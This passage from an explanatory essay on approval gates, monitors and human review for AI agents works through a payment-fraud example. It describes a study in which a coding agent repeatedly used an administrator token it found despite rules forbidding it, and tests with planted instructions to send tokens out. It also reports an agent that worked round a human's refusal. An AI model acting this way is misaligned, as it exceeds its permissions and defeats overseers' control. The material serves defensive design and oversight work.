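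Approval doesn't guarantee that the action happens, either. In Kubernetes, another webhook may later change the object, or the server may lose power before storing it. A log of approvals alone would therefore list some actions that never took place. OpenAI advises developers to record both the decision and the outcome of the action.

### When the payment changes after approval

Suppose the finance director approves the $18,400 payment to the packaging firm at two o'clock, and the pipeline sends the day's payments at five. At three, a fraudster persuades a clerk to change the firm's account number in the supplier list. At five, the pipeline finds the approval, looks up the firm's account number and sends the money to the fraudster. The approval was correct when the director gave it, but it identified the payee only by name, and the pipeline didn't look up the account number until three hours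 later.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about a version of it when they recommended scepticism towards designs that save time by remembering the result of an authority check. The system must then update the remembered results whenever someone's authority changes. An approval waiting in a queue is one such result.

The gate can close the gap by binding the approval to the exact payment:

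1. It writes the payment in a fixed format, including the account number itself, and computes a cryptographic hash, h = H(invoice, payee, account, amount, currency, date). The hash is a short fingerprint, and changing any of the fields will in practice produce a different one.
2. It shows the approver the same fields. If the answer is yes, it signs an approval containing h, an expiry time and a serial number.
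3. Immediately before sending, the component that holds the bank credentials computes the hash again from the order it is about to send. It sends that order only if the hashes match, the signature is valid, the approval has not expired and nobody has used the serial number before.

At five o'clock, the new account number produces a different hash, so the payment has to go back for approval. The signed token in Fatmi's system similarly ties an approval to one exact action. This doesn't help if the approver's screen doesn't show the account number, because the signature then covers a number the approver never saw.

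The hash covers only changes to the payment itself, so the other safeguards are needed too.

| Change after approval | Does the hash reveal it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody alters the account number | Yes | A new approval |
| The agent submits the same approval twice | No, because the payment is identical | The single-use serial number |
| The supplier reports that a criminal controls its account | No, because the payment is identical | Expiry, or a last check for blocks |
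| Another payment uses up the daily limit | No, because the payment is identical | Reserving the amount at approval |

The last case can arise without any delay. If the limit is $50,000 a day and two payments of $30,000 arrive together, the gate may check both against a daily total of zero and approve all $60,000. To prevent this, the gate has to check the limit and reserve the amount in a single operation, and release the reservation if the approval expires.

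An expiry time limits how old an approval can be, but an approval can still be out of date before it expires. The manufacturer could let the two o'clock approval expire at six, so that it covers the five o'clock run but not the next day's. If it expired before five, the director would have to approve the same payment again. The approval process that OpenAI describes for paused runs has no expiry step, so a developer who wants one has to add it.

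### When no answer comes

The gate also needs a limit on how long it waits for an answer. In Kubernetes, an administrator can set this limit for a webhook to between 1 and 30 seconds, and the default is 10. The "failurePolicy" setting determines what happens if the webhook returns an error or does not answer in time. "Fail", the default, rejects the request, so the gate fails closed, and "Ignore" lets the request continue, so the gate fails open.

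If a gate fails open, an attacker can disable or overload the checking service and then submit the forbidden request. Kubernetes (2022) points out that failing closed prevents this but can disrupt the cluster, and suggests a compromise in which critical checks fail closed and less critical ones fail open. Kubernetes also counts rejections caused by errors separately from those in which the webhook refused the request. Without separate counts, operators could mistake a broken gate that fails closed for a strict one.

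People need much longer than ten seconds to answer a request, but without a time limit the agent may wait forever. Amazon's guidance for building AI agents, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, recommends that a request nobody answers should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. For a payment, the safe default is usually to refuse it or keep holding it, because if unanswered requests were approved, a fraudulent payment could go through while the finance director was on holiday.

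AWS also sorts actions into three groups: those an agent takes alone, those it takes while notifying an operator, and those that need explicit approval. Notification is a monitor and doesn't block the action, so an absent operator delays only the third group. Keeping that group small limits the disruption when an approver is away, but it also means fewer actions are checked in advance.

#### When failing closed is dangerous

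Refusing an action is safe only if leaving it undone causes no harm, and sometimes the action is needed to repair a failure. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a webhook that rejects any new program without a certain label, and whose own program lacks that label. When the machine it runs on becomes unhealthy, Kubernetes tries to restart the webhook elsewhere, and the webhook rejects its own replacement. Similarly, if two webhooks check each other and both go down at once, neither can start.

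The security company Venafi describes an outage that followed a cluster upgrade. One of the cluster's control machines tried to update a configuration record while starting up, but the update timed out because the policy service that had to check it wasn't responding. The cluster's machines were then destroyed and re-created in an endless loop, and all its tenants lost service.

A gate can cause much the same trouble while working as configured. The UK's Ministry of Justice (2020) was replacing its cluster's control machines when the second one started without essential networking software. A label that exempted core system programs from the policy check had disappeared, so the check blocked them. The engineers tried to roll back the upgrade, but the rollback had to pass the same gate, so each new machine had the same problem. Meanwhile, the cluster ran on a single control machine.

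To prevent such failures, the Kubernetes project recommends excluding the webhook's own programs and the core system from its checks. Google Cloud automatically warns customers when a webhook intercepts certain critical system resources or has no working service behind it. But each exemption also lets actions go round the gate. By Anderson's rule, the exempt programs become part of the security mechanism, so the company has to control who can add an exemption.

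Holding a supplier's invoice overnight usually does little harm, so the payment gate can fail closed. A request to cancel a fraudulent payment or freeze an account should not wait for the same gate, because delay increases the loss. A step that only helps prepare an action can fail open if a later check covers the result. The Kubernetes documentation recommends this for webhooks that modify requests. If the service that fills in cost codes goes down, the manufacturer can let complete invoices continue and have the gate refuse incomplete ones.

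### Checks that run alongside the action

Waiting for a check takes time, so designers are tempted to start the check and the action together, as OpenAI's toolkit does by default with checks on an agent's input. OpenAI recommends making the agent wait for the check when starting early would be too costly or risky, and running the two in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. Running them in parallel is reasonable if the worst outcome is wasted computation, but not if the agent can make payments before the check finishes.

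Suppose the check takes two seconds and the agent needs five seconds to prepare its first payment. The payment is ready after seven seconds if the check runs first, but after five if both start together, and the check has normally finished by then. But if the check takes six seconds, the payment goes out before the check is done, so a parallel check protects the payment only when it finishes before the payment is ready.

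The manufacturer can keep most of the speed without this risk by starting the agent and the check together and holding the first payment until the check has finished. The wait is then the longer of the two times instead of their sum, so it is five seconds normally and six on the slow day. The agent may still waste some work, and everything it can do before the check finishes must be harmless, including reading files that it might pass on.

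Checks that run in parallel with one another, rather than with the action, are safer because they still block the action. Kubernetes runs its validating webhooks, which can reject requests, this way. The API server doesn't carry out a request until all of them have answered or timed out.

### Instructions compared with enforcement

A company can also tell an AI agent what not to do. Programmers often do this for coding agents by putting a rules file in the software project. The file can't hold or refuse an action, because the agent reads it and then acts on its own. Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, compared such a file with a gate in the preprint *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*.

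Dhuri ran the relevant tests on three agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Each agent worked on small projects that tempted it to cross one of four boundaries. It could use a forbidden route after the permitted one refused access, use a powerful credential left in a file to call a destructive function, obey a planted instruction to send its access token to a certain address, or make the project depend on an invented software package. Dhuri turned off the vendors' own permission prompts and gave each agent no file, a rules file or a neutral file. For the first three boundaries, a filter between the agent and a simulated service blocked a fixed list of requests whenever the agent had no file or the rules file. The filter used no AI model.

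With the filter in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 3 of 45 runs without a file and 2 of 45 with the rules file. All five were OpenCode runs, and the filter blocked all 11 requests. In one run with the rules file, the agent tried to call the destructive function seven times, once with an administrator's token from a backup file, although the rules prohibited using any credential it had not been given for the task. With the neutral file and no filter, similar requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service refused them in three of those.

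The experiment cannot show whether the rules file reduces crossings without a gate, because an error in Dhuri's script meant that agents with the file always ran behind the filter at these three boundaries. The difference between three attempts and two means nothing. There is some sign that the file had an effect, but five runs are too few to establish it. In all five destructive-boundary runs without a file, OpenCode used a token it had found, but no such token reached the service in the five runs with the rules file, where the filter blocked the only attempt.

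The agents also interpreted the same text differently. The rules file required protection against processing the same request twice, and told agents to implement exactly what each task asked. In a separate set of programming tasks, Codex CLI added the protection where the task had not asked for it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. The scores of Claude Code, OpenCode and a fourth agent, Gemini CLI, changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri acknowledges that Codex CLI's reading is defensible. A gate's rule can be badly written too, but it doesn't change when the company switches agents.

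The filter blocked eleven requests, seven of them from a single run, which is little evidence of how reliable it is. Its position is a better reason to trust it. The agents could reach only their vendor's service and the simulated one over the network, and the filter stood in front of the simulated one. But adding a package as a dependency did not involve a request to the simulated service, so the filter could not cover the fourth boundary, and one agent with the neutral file added the invented package to a project this way. The filter also did not examine the contents of requests, so its log could not show whether the blocked messages contained the access token, and it could block only what Dhuri had thought to list in advance.

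The manufacturer still has a reason to tell its agent about the 30-day rule for new accounts. An agent that follows the instruction will propose fewer payments that break the rule, and the gate will refuse any that it still proposes.

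## When a gate should refuse: costs, error rates and a worked example

Even a gate that checks every payment usually has to approve or refuse each one without knowing whether it is fraudulent. Suppose a fraud model gives the packaging firm's invoice a 2% chance of being fraudulent. The gate may still be right to refuse it, because approving a fraudulent invoice would cost the manufacturer far more than refusing an honest one.

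### From costs to a threshold

Let q be the probability that a payment is harmful, H the loss if a harmful payment goes out, and B the cost of refusing an honest one, such as a clerk's time and a late fee. Letting the payment through costs q·H on average, and refusing it costs (1 − q)·B. Refusing is cheaper when

q·H > (1 − q)·B, or equivalently q > B/(B + H).

If H is $10,000 and B is $50 (both figures are invented), the gate should refuse any payment with more than about a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent. If a fraud instead costs the whole payment, the threshold falls as the payment grows, from 45% for a $60 invoice to 0.27% for the $18,400 one. A company that uses one threshold for all payments will refuse too many small ones or too few large ones.

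*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this formula and points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In its example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because it may prevent further fraud, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2.1%. The threshold never falls below about 2%, because the profit the bank gives up grows with the payment.

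The formula is easy to misapply. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, sets the costs of a false alarm and a miss at 1 and 5 and gives the threshold as 1/5, but Elkan's formula gives 1/6. This error hardly matters when H is 200 times B. The model must also be calibrated, which is more important and is mentioned in the documentation. This means that about 2% of the payments it scores at 2% should be fraudulent.

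### When to hold a payment instead

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to decide. The literature calls this a "reject option", but rejecting a case means leaving it unclassified, so the equivalent in a payment gate is to hold the payment for someone else to decide. According to *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970), Chow's rule is to reject a case when the probability of the most likely answer is below a threshold, which depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that if either error costs 1 and rejection costs c, the classifier decides by itself only when the probability of a given class is below c or above 1 − c.

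A payment gate needs a rule that accounts for unequal costs. Let q be the probability that a payment is bad, H the cost of letting a bad payment through, and B the cost of refusing a good one. If a review costs K and always reaches the right answer, letting the payment through is cheapest when q is below K/H, refusing it is cheapest when q is above 1 − K/B, and holding it for review is cheapest in between. For example, if H is $10,000, B is $50 and K is $20, the gate should let payments through when q is below 0.2%, hold them when q is between 0.2% and 60%, and refuse them when q is above 60%.

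Reviewers also make mistakes, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the reviewer misses one fraud in five, holding a payment adds an expected loss of 0.2·q·H. The range in which holding is cheapest shrinks to between 0.25% and about 1.5%. Above that, the gate should refuse the payment without review. Doctors face a similar choice between leaving a patient untreated, ordering a test and starting treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds separating these options, both of which depend on the test's accuracy.

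A company may know how many reviews it can handle but not what each one costs. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies this situation by capping the share of cases that a classifier may leave undecided. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that such a cap leads to the same kind of rule as putting a price on each undecided case or limiting the risk on the cases decided automatically. The gate should hold the payments for which even the better immediate decision has a high expected cost, and these are not the payments most likely to be fraudulent. Refusing a payment with a 95% chance of fraud has an expected cost of only $2.50, so a review adds little. At 0.5%, approving and refusing both cost about $50 on average, and a review is worth the most.

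All these rules need good estimates of q. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact probabilities impossible in practice, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but tend to rank cases correctly, so he recommends finding their threshold by experiment.

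Even a good ranking may fail for a payment unlike anything in the training data. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call refusing such cases "novelty rejection" and distinguish it from "ambiguity rejection", where the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart. The manufacturer might hold its first invoice from a new country even if the model scores it at 0.01%.

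### What the gate saves compared with a monitor

Suppose the manufacturer can connect the same fraud detector to either a gate, which refuses flagged payments, or a monitor, which raises an alert after flagged payments have gone out. The values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of payments that are fraudulent | 0.1% (100 of 100,000) |
| d | Share of frauds the detector catches | 90% |
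| f | False-block rate, or false-alert rate for the monitor | 0.5% |
| H | Loss from a fraud | $10,000 |
| B | Cost of refusing an honest payment | $50 |
| I | Cost of investigating a false alert | $20 |
| r | Share of the loss recoverable after an alert | 20% |
| L | Cost of the gate's delay, per payment | $0 |

The average cost per payment is then:

- with the gate, p·(1−d)·H + (1−p)·f·B + L
- with the monitor, p·(1−d)·H + p·d·(1−r)·H + (1−p)·f·I

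Both miss the same frauds, so the first term cancels when we subtract one cost from the other. The gate's advantage per payment is

p·d·(1−r)·H − (1−p)·f·(B−I) − L.

Over 100,000 payments, the costs are roughly as follows.

| | No check | Monitor | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds nobody catches | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Unrecovered loss on the 90 frauds caught | – | $720,000 | $0 |
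| About 500 honest payments flagged | – | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $830,000 | $125,000 |

The gate costs about $705,000 less than the monitor, or $7.05 less per payment. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 80% of each loss that the company cannot recover. With the other figures unchanged, the monitor is cheaper only if the company can recover more than about 98.3% of each loss. Recovery can be that high when the error is corrected inside the company's own books, as with Citigroup's $81 trillion error.

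The gate would also lose its advantage if waiting for it cost more than $7.05 per payment, or if each false block cost more than about $1,460. Either could happen with an order for a part that keeps a factory running. The comparison doesn't show whether either check costs less than having no check. The gate would cost more than no check if its false-block rate rose above about 18%.

The example simplifies by using the same detector settings for both, which somewhat favours the gate. A true alert recovers only r·H, so the monitor should flag a payment when q exceeds I/(I + r·H), which is about 1% here, twice the gate's threshold. A monitor with its own setting would raise fewer false alerts, but this would save at most $10,000, so the gate would still be the better choice by a wide margin.

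### Why most refusals are wrong

The gate refuses 90 frauds and about 500 honest payments, so its precision, the share of refusals that are correct, is only about 15%. Precision is low because there are 999 honest payments for every fraud, and the gate wrongly refuses one in 200 of them. The formula for precision is p·d/(p·d + (1−p)·f), where p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, d is the share of frauds refused, and f is the share of honest payments refused. Catching every fraud would raise precision only to 17%, whereas cutting the false-block rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would raise it to 64%.

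Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how severe this effect can be in computer security. He imagined a small network that produces a million audit records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean that only about 2% of its alarms were real. Raising that share to two-thirds would require a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. He estimated that, in this setting, the share of correct alarms would have ranged from 0.15% to 15% across several detectors of the time.

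Tests of newer detectors can hide the problem because they contain far more attacks than real use does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their own detectors ranked an attacked session above a normal one about 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were attacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct. At the manufacturer's rate of 0.1%, the same arithmetic gives about 0.4%. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), two detectors of malicious instructions have a precision of 89% and 81% when one input in ten is malicious, but 7% and 4% when one in a thousand is.

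The share of frauds in the training data also affects what a score means. If half the training payments were fraudulent, a formula that Elkan proved converts a score of 90% to a 0.9% probability of fraud among the manufacturer's payments, and a score of 80% to 0.4%, which is below the refusal threshold.

A precision of 15% doesn't make the gate too strict, because the average refused payment is about thirty times as likely to be fraudulent as the threshold requires. But the clerk who handles the refusals sees five or six honest suppliers for every fraudster, and may conclude that the gate is usually wrong and release payments without checking them. Axelsson expected most operators to stop trusting a detector well before half its alarms were false. He based this on research in power stations and other plants, because nobody had yet run such experiments in intrusion detection.

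This loss of trust can cost more than the false blocks. If the clerk released 30 of the 90 frauds, the manufacturer would lose $300,000, twelve times the direct cost of all the false blocks. If someone switched the gate off, all 90 would go through. B should therefore include how each false block affects the way people treat the next refusal, although that is hard to measure. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

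Holding flagged payments for a quick check can help, because the clerk gets a question to answer ("is this the supplier's account number?") instead of a verdict that is usually wrong. At $20 per review, checking all 590 would cost about $12,000, less than half the cost of the false blocks.

### Three tiers

A company can't estimate q, H and B separately for every action an agent might take, but it can use the same reasoning to sort the actions into tiers.

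| Tier | Which actions belong in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Let through and record | Mistakes are cheap to undo | Assigning an invoice to a cost account |
| Hold | Mistakes are costly or impossible to undo, but the company needs the action and an approver can check it | Paying a supplier at a new account number |
| Always refuse | A mistake would be so costly that even a reviewer's occasional error is unacceptable, and the agent can do without the action | Deleting the only backup of the accounts |

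The first tier follows from the threshold. If correcting a wrong cost account takes $5 of a clerk's time and a false block costs $50, the gate should refuse an entry only if it is more than 91% likely to be wrong. In practice, the gate can let all such entries through and rely on the record to correct mistakes later. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important criterion for automating an action because it "converts an error into a cost".

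The last tier, refusal, is needed because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose that wrongly deleting the backup would cost $10 million and that one request in a thousand is wrong. If the reviewer misses one error in five, the expected loss is $2,000 per request, far more than the $50 cost of a needless refusal. This tier should be small. For *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, three computer-science students labelled 156 scenarios. The majority chose to let the agent act in 69, to make it ask permission in 71 and to refuse in only one. Three students is a small sample, and other scenarios could give a different balance.

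*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the gate applies its refusal rules first, then its approval rules, and sends everything else to a person. It classifies actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a different middle tier, in which the user receives a notification and has, for example, 30 seconds to cancel before the action becomes final. If the user is away, the action goes through unreviewed, so this tier is unsuitable for payments that can't be recovered. The guide also suggests that software could learn to approve an action automatically if the user always approves it. That is reasonable for the guide's example of web searches, but risky for payments. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a run of 100 has about a 90% chance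 of containing no fraud, so a clean record doesn't show that the next payment is safe.

### Rare catastrophes

One objection is that nobody knows p or H for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. If a mistake could cost $50 million and a false block costs $50, the threshold is one in a million. The company would need about three million independent actions without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below that threshold. That is thirty times as many actions as in the worked example, and the evidence would be of little use if the agent or its attackers changed in the meantime.

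Engineers can use irreversibility to set the tier without either number, because they can examine a tool in advance and establish whether its effects can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that can only be compensated for, and actions with no remedy. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding how an agent may carry out each action, uses a similar classification to determine which options are available rather than to adjust the estimated loss. Approval is an option for compensable and irreversible actions, but a trial run in a sandbox is never an option for irreversible commitments. CASEL still uses estimated risk to choose among the remaining options.

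This reply works for sorting actions, but reversibility is a poor guide to severity. Nobody can unsend a harmless thank-you email, while a mistaken block on a supplier is easy to lift but may stop deliveries in the meantime. Reading a confidential bid changes nothing in the company's systems, but it can be the first step in a leak. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, and its gate requires approval for three of them by default. The paper warns that these classes don't replace limits based on severity or authority, because a compensable action can still do serious harm. It also treats reversibility as a declaration about recovery, and some declarations hold only if the system is set up correctly, such as a deletion that is reversible only if the backup works.

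Holding every irreversible action would also lead to false blocks and tired reviewers again. For small payments, the company can limit H instead. If the agent can pay at most $100 at a time and $1,000 a day without approval, the most the company can lose from these payments is $1,000 a day, whatever the probability of fraud.

It can also change the tools, which is the only way to reduce the cost of undoing actions, according to *Revisable by Design*. Replacing permanent deletion with a trash folder moves the action to the first tier until someone empties the folder. Sending the day's payments in one batch keeps each one easy to cancel until the batch goes out.

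## People as approvers: how often they refuse and what gives them the right

Holding middle-tier payments for a person to review makes sense only if the person catches enough of the bad ones. With the costs in the manufacturer's example, holding a payment is never the cheapest choice if the reviewer misses more than about 60% of frauds, so the company would do better to approve or refuse every payment automatically. In an experiment published in August 2026, people approved 86% of the dangerous actions put to them.

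### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on a developer's computer. In its manual mode, a permission prompt appears before a command runs, and the developer approves or rejects it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this gate. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

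143 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command, while an AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the later 5% come from different people. Tiredness or habit would explain the fall, but so might differences between the testers. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly is more likely to reach the fiftieth, and might also have missed a dangerous command at the start. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to make the swap, or how many testers had seen 50 prompts by then.

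The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than working developers. They also knew that someone was watching, which may have made them more careful. The refusal rate among working developers could therefore be higher or lower. The study also comes from a company with an interest in the result, since the company announces in the same article that the classifier will replace the prompts by default. An independent replication would make the finding much more convincing. But even if developers with something at stake refused three times as often as the testers, they would still miss 59% of dangerous commands, which is about the point where the manufacturer's reviews stop being worthwhile.

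### Why people approve prompts and reject plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were acceptable. The swapped-command test is better evidence. Users refuse about 3% of ordinary prompts, and the testers refused 13.6% of dangerous ones, so a dangerous command was only four or five times as likely to be refused. The comparison is rough because the two groups worked in different settings. But if one command in a thousand were dangerous, fewer than one refusal in 200 would stop a dangerous command at these rates.

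The same product also asks users to approve plans, in which the agent describes work before starting it. Users reject 39% of these plans, which shows that they are willing to refuse the agent. The rejection rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because people also reject plans when they prefer a different approach.

A plan is easier for users to judge than a command because it arrives less often, describes the work in ordinary language, and concerns something they have an opinion about. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys how agents ask for approval and finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Some show only the question "Allow this action?" The most informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, accompany file edits and plans.

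*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file damage involving AI agents and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 31 of these reports, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

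A person who approves a plan instead of each step answers fewer questions, but the agent may then do something the person didn't check, as happens when a payment changes after approval. The agent may depart from the plan, or the plan may omit the one command that matters. For example, the finance director can approve "pay this week's packaging invoices" without seeing that one of them has a new account number. The pipeline would still have to compare each payment with the approved plan and hold any that the plan does not cover.

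A long run of approvals is also poor evidence that the user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Software that stops requesting approval because the user always grants it could therefore be relying on approvals the user gave without reading the requests.

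### Approval without review outside software

Professional training doesn't guarantee a real review either. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims in which the treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed off on the rejections in batches, so approving meant refusing to pay. At that rate, one person could get through 300,000 claims in 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Cigna disputed the account, describing the system as a way to speed up payment for routine treatments and pointing out that the review came after the patient had received care.

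Giving the doctors fewer cases would help, but it might not be enough. People tend to rely on a machine's output even when they have time to check it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow the machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of the research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found this bias in experts and novices, and in teams and individuals. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

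A small trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found a similar effect with newer technology. All 44 physicians had taken a course on using AI. Half received language model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those given advice without planted errors. The trial shows that the bad advice did harm, but it didn't measure how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

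Automation bias is hard to unlearn when the machine is usually right. If one in a thousand of the manufacturer's payments is fraudulent, a clerk who approves every payment is right 99.9% of the time. Improving the agent makes the bias harder to unlearn, because the clerk then finds something wrong even less often.

### What a refusal right needs

A clerk at a manufacturer who reviews 400 payments an afternoon, and who will be reprimanded for delaying the wrong one, can press "reject" but has no right to refuse. Heavy industry has a similar problem, because a junior worker may be the first to notice that an expensive operation has become dangerous.

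US regulations for offshore oil and gas operations require companies to give everyone on a facility "stop-work authority". Company procedures must let anyone stop work or decline a task that poses an imminent risk of serious harm, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility determines that the danger has passed. The manufacturer could copy this by letting any clerk hold a payment but allowing only the finance director to release it.

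Article 13 of the International Labour Organization's Convention 155, adopted in 1981, requires ratifying countries to protect workers from "undue consequences" for leaving a situation that they had reasonable justification to believe presented an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. The belief doesn't have to prove correct. Approvers need the same protection for reasonable refusals that turn out to be wrong. About 85% of refusals at the manufacturer's fraud gate stop an honest payment, and if the company punished clerks for each of these, they would soon stop refusing. The convention would not help them, because a suspicious invoice endangers nobody's life, so the company would have to write this protection into its own rules.

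A written rule may not remove the fear of reprisals. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, its owner commissioned a survey of the crew. The US commission on the disaster reported that 46% of those surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Companies can also discourage refusals without disciplining anyone, for instance by judging clerks on how many payments they clear.

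If the clerk has four hours to review 400 payments, each gets 36 seconds. If a proper check means phoning the supplier and takes five minutes, the clerk can do only 48 in that time. It would be better for the clerk to check only the payments that the fraud detector flags. In the earlier example, it flagged about 590 of 100,000, which would take 49 hours to check at five minutes each. The company also has to decide what happens on a busy day. It can keep payments on hold until the clerk reaches them, which makes the backlog visible so that someone can add staff. If the clerk instead has to finish by five o'clock, the reviews get shorter without anyone noticing.

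The clerk also needs information from sources other than the agent. If the screen shows only the agent's summary ("invoice matches supplier record"), the clerk has nothing to compare it with. With the original invoice, the old and new account numbers and the reason for the hold, the clerk could judge independently. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action, so people can save their attention for actions they can't undo.

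A refusal also has to prevent the agent from doing the same thing another way. One person interviewed for the same study had refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. If a clerk rejects a payment and later finds that the agent split it into two smaller ones, the clerk learns that refusing is pointless.

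### What the law requires

#### Decisions based solely on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. This intervention can happen after the decision, as in an appeal, so Article 22 does not always require an approval gate.

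The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid the restriction by adding an employee who clicks "approve". European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, which require meaningful oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score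 and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refused loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that applicants would lose their protection if only the bank's step counted, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no duty to.

Article 22 would therefore still apply to a process in which a loan officer confirms every score. The Court did not specify how often a lender must follow the score to count as drawing strongly on it. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence anyway, as with Claude Code's 97%, because the scores might be good.

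#### Logging and oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for recording and human control in "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit scoring. The manufacturer's invoice agent would probably not qualify. Article 12 requires only a monitor, in the form of automatic event logs. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the text, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on sale and while it is in use.

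Article 14 deals with human oversight. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable the people who oversee it to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. ("Override" here means rejecting the machine's output, not releasing a refused action.)

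Most of these powers are not gates. A person may be able to reverse an output, but the output need not wait for that person, and a stop button affects only what happens after someone presses it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

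The duty to enable awareness of automation bias looks weak if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent the bias, because overseers who know about it will still be subject to it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time for each case, but the article doesn't specify this.

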